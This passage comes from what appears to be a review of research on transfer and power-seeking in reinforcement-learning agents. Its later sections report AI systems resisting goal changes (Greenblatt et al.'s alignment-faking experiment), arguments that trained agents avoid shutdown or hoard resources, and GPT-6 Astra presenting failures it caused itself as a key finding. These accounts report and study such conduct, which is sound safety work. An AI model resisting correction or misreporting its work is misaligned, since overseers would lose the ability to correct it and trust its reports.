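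Yuan and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, to test whether their model's skill in combining string functions carried over to another task. The model had learned the basics of Countdown from examples, but its reward training used only string functions. It solved about 17% of three-number puzzles before reward training, 20% after training on single functions and 35% after training that included pairs. On four-number puzzles, the version trained on pairs solved about 6%, while the others stayed near zero. A model that had trained on pairs but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. Reward training therefore seems to have taught something more general than the order of string functions. This may be a habit of working through a problem in parts rather than planning, since a solver can also reach the target by trying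 combinations without looking ahead.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself and drew each solution as a tree, in which every branch is a smaller calculation. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and produced trees of shapes they had not seen, so they had not simply memorised whole solutions. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Even at the same depth, they remained unreliable on trees that lean to the right, such as larger versions of $95 + (18 - 14)$. A possible reason is that the model writes such an expression from left to right, so it has to write the 95 before calculating the 4. To do that reliably, it would need to identify the intermediate result it needs in advance.

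## How far the skill carries over to new environments

Yuan and colleagues found that practice with string functions helped a model solve Countdown puzzles, but both are short problems that the model solves with one written answer. An agent that moves from an online shop to a simulated household also faces new observations, commands and ways to fail. Two studies from early 2026 measured this kind of transfer by training a language model in one environment and testing it in others.

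### One training environment, five tests

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in five text environments: WebShop (shopping in a store), ALFWorld (household tasks), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (finding and moving objects in a grid world). SearchQA, TextCraft and ALFWorld reward only complete success. In WebShop and BabyAI, according to the paper's formulas, the agent gets one graded reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the episode. The paper calls these two environments "dense", although that term usually means that rewards arrive along the way.

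The first experiments tested transfer within each environment, with tasks classed as easy or hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded at them. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, a gain of 60.1 points. The same procedure raised scores on hard tasks by 68.3 points in ALFWorld, 31.4 in TextCraft, 28.2 in BabyAI and 10.7 in SearchQA.

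Most of these gains are very large. But the "hard" tasks here are those the untrained model often failed, which don't necessarily need longer plans. An agent that has learned how the shop's search box and product pages work will do better on every kind of purchase. The order of practice made less difference. Xi and colleagues favour practising easy tasks before hard ones, which gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

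They then tested each trained model in the other four environments. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, these models had no further training before the tests. The table shows the larger model's scores, with the average change over the four environments it had not trained in:

| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
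| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Training raised scores in the environment used for training by 15 to 65 points, but the average change in other environments ranged from −3.2 to +6.7 points. For the smaller model, the average change in other environments ranged from −0.7 to +6.3 points.

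Fifteen of the 20 individual changes in the table are positive, so there is some transfer. But more than half of the net gain comes from BabyAI, which requires little background knowledge and lists the valid actions at every step. The TextCraft and BabyAI tests contain only 100 and 90 tasks, so changes of a few points there may be noise.

The largest gain came from training in SearchQA, which raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search bar and got a page of irrelevant products. The model trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item. This skill did carry over, but it is a skill at using search engines, which both environments have.

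The largest loss was also in WebShop, where BabyAI training cut the score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the agent comes to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions, gets worse at reasoning over many steps, and then fails to produce valid actions elsewhere. But the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation.

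Revising a failed approach is closer to choosing subgoals, and in one published example this skill did not carry over. An agent trained in SearchQA narrowed its queries after a failed search until it found the answer, but an agent trained in ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search and failed.

### Adding more training environments

Solway and colleagues' analysis suggests that varied tasks should favour reusable subgoals. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. It usually kept most of what it had learned first. For example, a model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed (86.5 to 86.3). However, SearchQA training lowered an earlier TextCraft score from 80.9 to 71.6. Earlier training also sometimes hindered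 later learning, as when a model trained first in ALFWorld reached only 75.6 in BabyAI, against 88.8 without the ALFWorld training.

Training in a second environment did little to improve transfer to unfamiliar ones. Averaged over all 20 ordered pairs of training environments, the published scores in the three remaining environments are about 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 points after training in a single environment. The order of training sometimes mattered more than the addition of a second environment. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, while the reverse order gave 25.0, well below the untrained model's 33.6.

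Xi and colleagues also trained models in all five environments, either in sequence or on a random mixture, and the two approaches gave comparable results. A developer who knows which environments an agent will work in can therefore train it in all of them without losing much performance in any. But Xi and colleagues held out no environment for testing, so these runs can't show whether variety produces a more general skill.

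### When training lowers scores elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got a less encouraging result with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their four environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, one-box Sokoban, and SciWorld, the simulated science laboratory also used in the BPO study. The reward was nearly outcome-only, with 10 for success, 0 for failure, and a 0.1 penalty for each invalid action.

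The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, which would have left nothing to lose there. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of reward training in WebShop. The other had a supervised warm-up, in which it imitated expert runs in SciWorld along with recorded attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop by the first starting model. These are the success rates for the model with the warm-up, averaged over three runs:

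| Reward training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after warm-up) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

All 12 scores outside the training environment are lower than they were before reward training. (Another table in the paper gives 17.8% instead of 30.5% for the ALFWorld-trained model in WebShop, which would make that loss larger.)

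Liu and colleagues emphasise that training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, generalises better to SciWorld than training on ALFWorld does, although ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve walking through rooms and handling objects. But both kinds of training lowered the SciWorld score, to 13.0% after Sokoban and 10.0% after ALFWorld. WebShop training lowered it less than either. When the researchers trained on Sokoban for twice as long, the score fell to 9.7%, so the advantage over ALFWorld disappeared.

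Of the four training environments, SciWorld produced the model that held up best elsewhere, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. The researchers link this order to *state information richness* and *planning complexity*. State information richness is the amount of text the agent has to read at each step. They estimate planning complexity from the average length of 128 attempts by the warmed-up model, counting every failure as 50 steps.

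| Training environment | Rank for robustness elsewhere | Characters per state | Average attempt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 1 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 2 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 4 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Four environments can't establish much about two properties. Neither column gives the observed order by itself, and Liu and colleagues looked for explanations after seeing the results. Four environments can be ranked in only 24 ways, so trying several properties and combinations has a good chance of producing a match by luck. The measure of planning complexity is also doubtful. If the model solved about 14% of the Sokoban puzzles, as in its main test, failures alone would contribute about 43 of the 44 steps. A task with a short plan could get the same figure because its commands are confusing. Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative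 rather than conclusive.

The two studies also found opposite effects for the same pair of environments. Training on ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger model from 28.6 to 34.3, but lowered that of Liu and colleagues' model from 38.3% to 30.5%. The models came from different families, and Liu and colleagues' model had already learned from WebShop attempts, so it had more WebShop skill to lose. Liu and colleagues' prompts also listed the valid actions in ALFWorld, while Xi and colleagues' did not. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference reversed the result.

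### Distractors, written reasoning and warm-up

Liu and colleagues tested one of their two properties directly. They added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts, without changing the tasks or rewards. In ALFWorld, the agent might read about a cracked bowl near the sink that had nothing to do with its task. They added advertisements to WebShop pages and descriptions of objects that the player couldn't reach to Sokoban boards.

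Across both starting models, adding distractors raised 11 of the 15 scores outside the training environment, lowered three and left one unchanged. The WebShop-trained model with the warm-up improved most clearly, from 17.0% to 25.8% in ALFWorld. This was the only score to end up above its level before reward training. In the other cases, distractors at best reduced the drop in score.

This experiment is better evidence than the ranking because it changes one thing and measures the effect. It supports the claim about information, but it isn't evidence about planning complexity, which Liu and colleagues didn't vary. Practice at ignoring irrelevant details, such as a cracked bowl, probably makes an agent better at finding the relevant line on a cluttered page, but the agent would still have to decide what to do with that line.

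Written reasoning had a larger effect. When the model had to act without reasoning first, the ALFWorld-trained version solved 1.0% of WebShop tasks instead of 30.5%, and the SciWorld-trained version solved 6.2% of ALFWorld tasks instead of 19.8%. In the training environment, reasoning sometimes lowered performance. The warmed-up model reached about 75% in Sokoban without it and 50% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only where it trained. However, they turned reasoning off during both training and testing, so the model may have needed it only to cope with an unfamiliar task. Reasoning also didn't always help in new environments, since WebShop-trained models did better in Sokoban without it.

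The supervised warm-up included examples from WebShop but not from Sokoban, and it helped preserve performance only on WebShop. After training on Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 38.3% to 34.0% for the model with the warm-up and from 34.4% to 15.0% for the model without it. After training on WebShop, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% for the model with the warm-up and barely changed for the model without it (12.5% to 12.8%). So a model that holds up well in a second environment may do so because of the examples it imitated, rather than anything it learned from the final reward.

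### What a higher score can hide

Suppose a task in an unfamiliar environment takes ten commands, and the agent chooses the right subgoals half the time. Each command has a 0.95 probability of being accepted, and one rejected command ruins the attempt. The agent succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.95^{10}$, or about 30%. If training elsewhere has taught it to format commands more carefully, so that 99% are valid, but hasn't changed its choice of subgoals, it succeeds about 45% of the time. That 15-point gain is larger than all but one of the gains Xi and colleagues' larger model made outside its training environment.

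Persistence can have the same effect. An agent that used to give up after one empty drawer may learn to keep opening drawers, and it will find more knives without any better idea of where they are. Habits in using tools can have this effect too, as with the search queries in WebShop. A higher average may also mean that the model does more often what it could already do, as with the pass@k results.

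To separate these from subgoal choice, an experimenter could build pairs of tasks in an environment that training never included. In both tasks, the agent has to fetch medicine from a cabinet, and a key hangs in the hall. The cabinet is locked in one task and open in the other. The useful number is the difference in how often the agent fetches the key:

$$D = P(\text{fetches key} \mid \text{locked}) - P(\text{fetches key} \mid \text{open})$$

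If an untrained model fetches the key 60% of the time when the cabinet is locked and 20% when it is open, $D$ is 0.4. If reward training in another environment raises these rates to 80% and 40%, the model fetches the key more often in both cases, but $D$ is still 0.4. If training instead changes the rates to 80% and 10%, $D$ rises to 0.7, and the model has become better at fetching the key only when it helps.

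The agent should choose from a numbered list of valid actions, so that formatting can't affect the result, and should have the same number of turns before and after training. Another control would be a model trained for the same length of time in the same environment, but rewarded only for valid commands. Neither study reports such a comparison. Their scores therefore measure how much performance transfers, but not how much of that transfer is due to subgoal choice.

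### What an agent that is good at many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can achieve enough multi-step goals in an environment must contain a *world model* of it, however the agent was trained. A world model here is an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

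The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its rules must not change. The agent observes the full state, receives a goal as an instruction and follows a fixed rule without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "get the key, then open the door", or a choice between sequences. Its *depth* $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can then recover the environment's probabilities with an error of at most

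$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose the lock in the room is worn, so that turning the key opens the door only 70% of the time, and the door locks again after each try. An experimenter tells the agent either to step left and then have the door open at most 60 times in 100 tries, or to step right and then have it open more than 60 times. A competent agent steps right, because the door is more likely to open more than 60 times. If the number is 80, it steps left. The experimenter changes the number and finds that the agent switches sides at about 70, and so learns how often the lock works without looking inside the network.

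Each try adds two subgoals, turning the key and getting the required result, so 100 tries make a goal of depth 201. With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the error is about 0.05 for 100 tries and about 0.15 for ten. An agent therefore needs more accurate knowledge to achieve longer goals. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results does not need a world model.

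*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. For random agents, $\delta$ must be below one half. An agent that flips a coin to choose left or right always does at least half as well as the best agent, so it would meet a weaker requirement even though its choices contain no information about the lock. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

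Narrow training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that meets these conditions. A WebShop agent can be good at buying the product a shopper describes without being able to visit ten products in a set order or identify which of two links is more likely to fail. The theorem requires some success on every goal that the proof uses. If the agent always fails at one of them, $\delta$ is 1 and the bound is useless. The agent that memorised a route through the locked room doesn't even accept different goals.

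In practice the requirement may be looser. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. These agents learned from recordings of random behaviour, so the experiment doesn't test what agents learn from rewards given only at the end of a task.

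The theorem proves that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. A large enough collection of learned rules could also contain it. Evidence like the edits to the Sokoban agent's plan can show that an agent uses the information to plan.

The theorem covers new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge, including which of two things that change together causes the other. Suppose a green light comes on at the same moment as a door unlocks. An agent can plan perfectly in the original room without knowing whether the lock controls the light or the light controls the lock, but it needs to know this in a new building where someone has cut the wire between them.

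### Frontier agents

The largest commercial models handle a much wider range of long tasks than the small models in these experiments. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can explore unfamiliar environments and solve the tasks in them. On 96% of the levels, it used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline. OpenAI also reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

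The ARC-AGI-3 result in particular is hard to explain without some skill that carries over between environments. An agent that has to work out what the task is can't rely on a memorised route, and formatting and persistence alone wouldn't make it more efficient than people.

Models still show weaknesses in ordinary work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six models did on 11 tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that a model could take over the task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 65%. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.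 In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra missed a necessary intermediate step, which was to check that the runs could finish. It set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch AI repeated the test with six newer models in November. None met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

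These results show what frontier agents can do, but not how much of that ability came from final rewards. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Developers of such models don't publish the full list of training tasks and rewards. The training may have included demonstrations, rewards for intermediate steps, or practice in environments much like the tests, any of which could explain a high score. A failure on Epoch AI's tasks could simply mean that the training lacked similar tasks.

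Outsiders can't compare such a model before and after training on final rewards alone. Xi et al. and Liu et al. ran their own reward training, so they could compare their models before and after it. But their models had at most 8 billion parameters and were trained in at most five environments.

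## When subgoal choice becomes a general tendency to seek power or resources

An agent that is good at choosing subgoals acquires money, computing power or access only when its task requires them. Some researchers expect training on long tasks to produce a broader tendency to seek resources. Resources help with so many tasks that an agent might learn to seek them everywhere, even where nobody wants it to.

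### From useful subgoals to convergent ones

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the rule of thumb that, other things being equal, training favours the goals most consistently correlated with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training on a wide range of them could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring resources. They combine this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. Staying in operation is one such subgoal, but a robot whose only goal is to fetch one coffee needs to keep running only until it has done so. Ngo and colleagues therefore worry most about goals that cover long periods and many situations.

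Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, makes a related argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 post on a public forum. Developers can earn a lot from models that handle tasks like running a company, and such tasks reward gaining resources and influence. Hubinger argues that enough of this training would produce a coherent agent with long-term goals, whereas lighter training mostly brings out characters that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Most such agents would want to keep their goals, so they would behave well during training to avoid being changed. Final rewards would then stop correcting those goals, because the agents would get the rewards regardless of what their goals were.

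In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 20–25%. By late 2025, Hubinger thought the process had mostly not begun, because developers did little training on long-term goals in the real world. Hubinger expected that to change, and gave the example of Vending-Bench, a test in which a model must run a business profitably.

Each step of the argument depends on the training tasks, and the later steps also depend on transfer:

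| Step | What the training tasks must be like | What must carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses subgoals that help with its task | Long, but completed often enough to learn from | Nothing beyond the training tasks |
| It gains resources on many tasks | Extra resources must raise the reward | Nothing yet, since each task can teach this separately |
| It seeks resources on unfamiliar tasks | Varied, with few cases where seeking resources is useless or costly | The habit, to new environments |
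| It seeks them against people's wishes | No reliable penalty for doing so | The habit, to larger scales and real consequences |

Long tasks teach an agent to gain resources only if the resources help it succeed. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task and asks for a bigger budget in four of them. Three of those four attempts succeed, and one of the other four does. By the rule that Abdulsalam and colleagues derived for GRPO, the net push toward asking is the difference between the two success rates, $3/4 - 1/4$, or 0.5. If two attempts of each kind succeed, the push is zero, however long the task is. Some tasks, such as a mathematics problem with a fixed time limit, give the agent no opportunity to ask for a bigger budget.

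The evidence for transfer is weaker. The small models in the cross-environment studies transferred little of what they learned, and some of that was skill with search engines. However, a capable agent may not need a learned habit of seeking resources. If it can plan in an unfamiliar environment, it can work out there that more computing power would help. Whether it then seeks more resources depends on whether they always help it achieve its final goal and whether anything else it values holds it back.

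### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, turned part of the convergence thesis into mathematics. It defines the *power* of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there on, across many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

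Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy for $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, and the factor in front keeps the total finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a workshop with nine rooms, where it can move freely and stay in any room. We randomly assign ten different rewards, one to each room and one to the "off" state. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, the best policy is to go to the place with the highest reward and stay there. The highest reward is in a room in nine arrangements out of ten, so the best policy usually keeps the robot running.

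The theorems generalise this count. Suppose the options available from state A include a copy of those available from state B. Then, for any set of rewards, at least as many arrangements give A more power than B as give B more power than A. Under a further condition on which states the agent can reach by other actions, at least as many arrangements also make moving to A optimal as make moving to B optimal. Because an agent that is switched off has only one option, most arrangements favour staying on.

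Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems show much less than the case for catastrophe needs. They compare the numbers of possible reward functions, but an agent acts on the one it has. An agent that values being off above everything else will switch itself off, even if agents with the same values assigned to different outcomes would stay on. Training also doesn't choose an agent's values by shuffling them. Thorstad compares this to a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. The person's kindness isn't a lucky accident just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

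Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how one counts states. If one replaces the robot's "off" state with a wing of 90 rooms that it can never leave and where it can only count sheep, 90 of the 99 places are in that wing, so most arrangements favour going there. Adding such rooms would seem to be an easy fix for the danger. A sensible agent would presumably regard the 90 rooms as much the same as being off, but in that case the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour even before the change.

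The theorems also don't show that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Turner and colleagues only conjectured this, for $\gamma$ close to 1. They define power as the ability to achieve goals, so an agent with a benign goal, such as saving whales, can also seek it.

Later work dropped the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, covers any decision-maker that can be steered towards different outcomes by changing its settings, such as its reward function. If more outcomes require power than don't, most settings lead it to seek power. The paper adds that this doesn't prove that people will build such agents. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking in learned policies only to the extent that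 they optimise the reward they were trained on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has also argued that trained policies don't optimise reward.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the theorem to trained agents. They assume the agent learns some goal, which may differ from the training reward, and consider every goal that would have produced the same behaviour in training. Then they put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

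Any of these goals for which shutting down is best can be altered by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly. The agent then does better by avoiding shutdown, because it can collect the larger reward many times. The altered goal fits the training as well as the original, because neither state came up in training. If there are $n$ such states, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine states.

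A state counts towards $n$ only if the agent's expected visits to it, after discounting, add up to more than one. For a state that takes $k$ steps to reach and in which the agent can then stay, this means

$$\frac{\gamma^{k-1}}{1-\gamma} > 1$$

A state ten steps away easily meets the condition when $\gamma = 0.9$, where the left side is about 3.9, but fails it when $\gamma = 0.5$, where the left side is about 0.004.

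The result depends on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. These include that training picks at random among the goals that fit the agent's training, and that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. Together, these assumptions mean that nothing the agent learned about familiar states affects what it wants in unfamiliar ones. Real networks generalise, which could make the danger larger or smaller. An agent that learned to value money in training may also value it in new situations, while one that learned to stop when its work is done may still stop.

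The theorem also applies only when rewards are never negative, whereas the Sokoban agents received a small penalty for every step, which gives an agent with nothing left to gain a reason to stop. An agent whose goal is to finish one task also has no reward to collect repeatedly, so it has a reason to stay on only until the task is done.

### Divergence, restraint and timing

Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine whether different goals call for the same subgoals, including when an agent's basic desires are random. Thorstad reports that Gallow finds some bias towards keeping options open, but few other convergent goals. Keeping options open need not mean taking power from people. Removing people from control might close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to deal with. In many cases, goals call for different means, which Gallow calls *instrumental divergence*.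 For example, more computing power helps an agent prove a theorem but does little to help it deliver a letter by noon.

One critic objected that convergence is about getting into a better position to act later, so an analysis of single choices misses the point. Gallow replied that the paper extends its results to sequences of decisions. A different objection seems stronger for trained agents. Developers choose tasks that people will pay for rather than random ones, and money, access and computing power help with many of them. Assuming random desires may therefore understate how often training rewards these subgoals, although it is still a fair way to test the claim that almost any goal leads to them.

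Thorstad also objects that a subgoal can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they value other things too. An agent that has learned to value honesty or human welfare might hold back in the same way. Ngo and colleagues doubt that such restraint would be reliable in a very capable agent. If the agent wants to make as much money as possible and its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, its search for new strategies is likely to find some that it considers honest and we don't.

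The timing objection concerns only one convergent goal, preserving an agent's present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't violate this requirement when it stops pursuing that goal.

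But an agent that plans ahead and wants as many paperclips as possible over the next year can predict that a version of itself with another goal would make fewer, which gives it a reason to prevent the change now. The timing argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about what rationality requires, not what trained agents will do. Final rewards could teach an agent to protect its goals only if something threatened to change them partway through a training task, and most tasks contain no such threat. An agent that does protect its goals is more likely to have worked out the benefit for itself than to have learned to do so from rewards.

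### Goals that outlast the episode

An agent that cares only about the current episode has little use for resources that would help it only after the episode ends. Can training that ends each episode with a reward produce an agent that cares about what happens afterwards? In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the unit that developers call an episode, such as a game of chess, from the period over which training directly penalises a model for failing to optimise. The two can differ, though people tend to assume they are the same.

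Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 and giving 10 to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, an agent trained with a plain policy gradient learns to take the 1, because each day's update depends only on that day's reward. Krueger and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with simple agents in 2020. They also found that Q-learning, which was supposed to ignore later episodes too, sometimes learned to give almost 90% of the time. This is probably because the agent tends to repeat its choices. On days when it gives, it has often just received 10 from the day before, so it comes to associate giving with that reward.

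Selecting among whole agents can have a similar effect. If developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they favour any agent that gives up reward in early games to do better in the last one.

GRPO scores each attempt only against others at the same task, so by itself it doesn't directly push an agent to care about later episodes, though it may not prevent this either. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The goal of collecting as many as possible over all time could earn the same reward, and training might settle on it because it is simpler. The two goals lead to different behavior only if the model has a chance to invest, for example by spending its last two minutes on a mine that will produce gold tomorrow. A model with the long-term goal would then collect fewer coins in the ten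 minutes and earn less reward, so training would discourage the goal. Such tasks can correct the goal only if they are in the training set, as with the altered rooms that expose a key collector.

Ngo and colleagues also expect simplicity to favour broad goals, since "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions until a particular time". InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. Greenblatt and colleagues provided more direct evidence in a 2024 experiment, in which Claude models explicitly planned beyond the current episode to stop training from changing their goals. The experiment shows that language models can reason about what happens after an episode, but it doesn't show that rewards at the end of long tasks gave them goals that extend beyond an episode.

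### How a means becomes an end

An agent that seeks resources for the sake of something else could also come to value them for their own sake, like the key collector in the locked room. Langosco and colleagues produced a real case of this in a game where opening a chest brings reward and each chest needs its own key. During training there were more chests than keys, so an agent that picked up every key it could find did well. In the test there were more keys than chests, and the agent went on collecting keys, most of which could no longer open anything.

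The keys themselves had never brought any reward. They were scarce throughout training, so another key was always useful, and the agent never had to learn when to stop collecting them. An agent that is always short of money or computing power in training might likewise learn to keep acquiring more.

In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers whether a fictional future AI system could develop drives to learn new things and accumulate resources because these help in so many environments, much as people came to care about reputation and achievement. But Kokotajlo notes that the goals developers intend would also earn high reward in training, so it isn't clear why the system would learn substitutes instead. Three forecasters put the chance that substitute goals, including ones unrelated to resources, would feature prominently in the system at 50%, 80% and 50%, though they describe themselves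 as extremely uncertain.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about language models from the result with keys and chests, since any current model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Ngo and colleagues answer this kind of objection by distinguishing a model's understanding from its goals. Training determines the goals by favouring whatever earns reward and is easy to learn, and a model can understand what its developers meant without adopting it as a goal. Neither side has settled how often this happens in large language models. Pretraining gives them a much better grasp of what people intend than Langosco and colleagues' agent had, but a model that can explain a goal correctly won't necessarily act on it.

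*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (AAAI 2026) uses an example with three states to show how much harm can come from valuing a means slightly too much. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and arrives at an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and then returns it to the common state. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

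Let $M$ be 20 and $\epsilon$ be 0.01. A full round takes about 102 steps, 100 of them in the common state, and earns $20 - 1 = 19$, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1. A full round then appears to earn 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal appears to earn 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true average is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any mistaken reward above about 0.2, which is only 1% of the prize, has the same effect.

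The paper describes such mistakes as a mixture of true reward and value:

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Here $V_*$ is the value of each state under the best policy, and $\beta$ measures how far the designer has confused the two. The definition also allows $\hat{r}$ to be rescaled or shifted, which doesn't affect the best policy. With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of about 0.06 is enough to trap the agent. The paper proves that any fixed amount of confusion, however small, traps the agent if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

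When a reward is learned from people's choices, steps towards a goal are easily mistaken for the goal itself, because people choose things for what they lead to. In one experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learned reward gave credit for climbing a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Similarly, if people want an agent to shut down and the learned reward gives credit for steps towards shutdown, the agent may stay on to keep repeating them.

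Milestone rewards can build this mistake into the reward, as the bonus for picking up the key in the locked room did. When only the outcome is rewarded, the mistake would have to arise in what the agent learns, as it did with the keys and chests.

### Instrumental behaviour during OLMo-3's training

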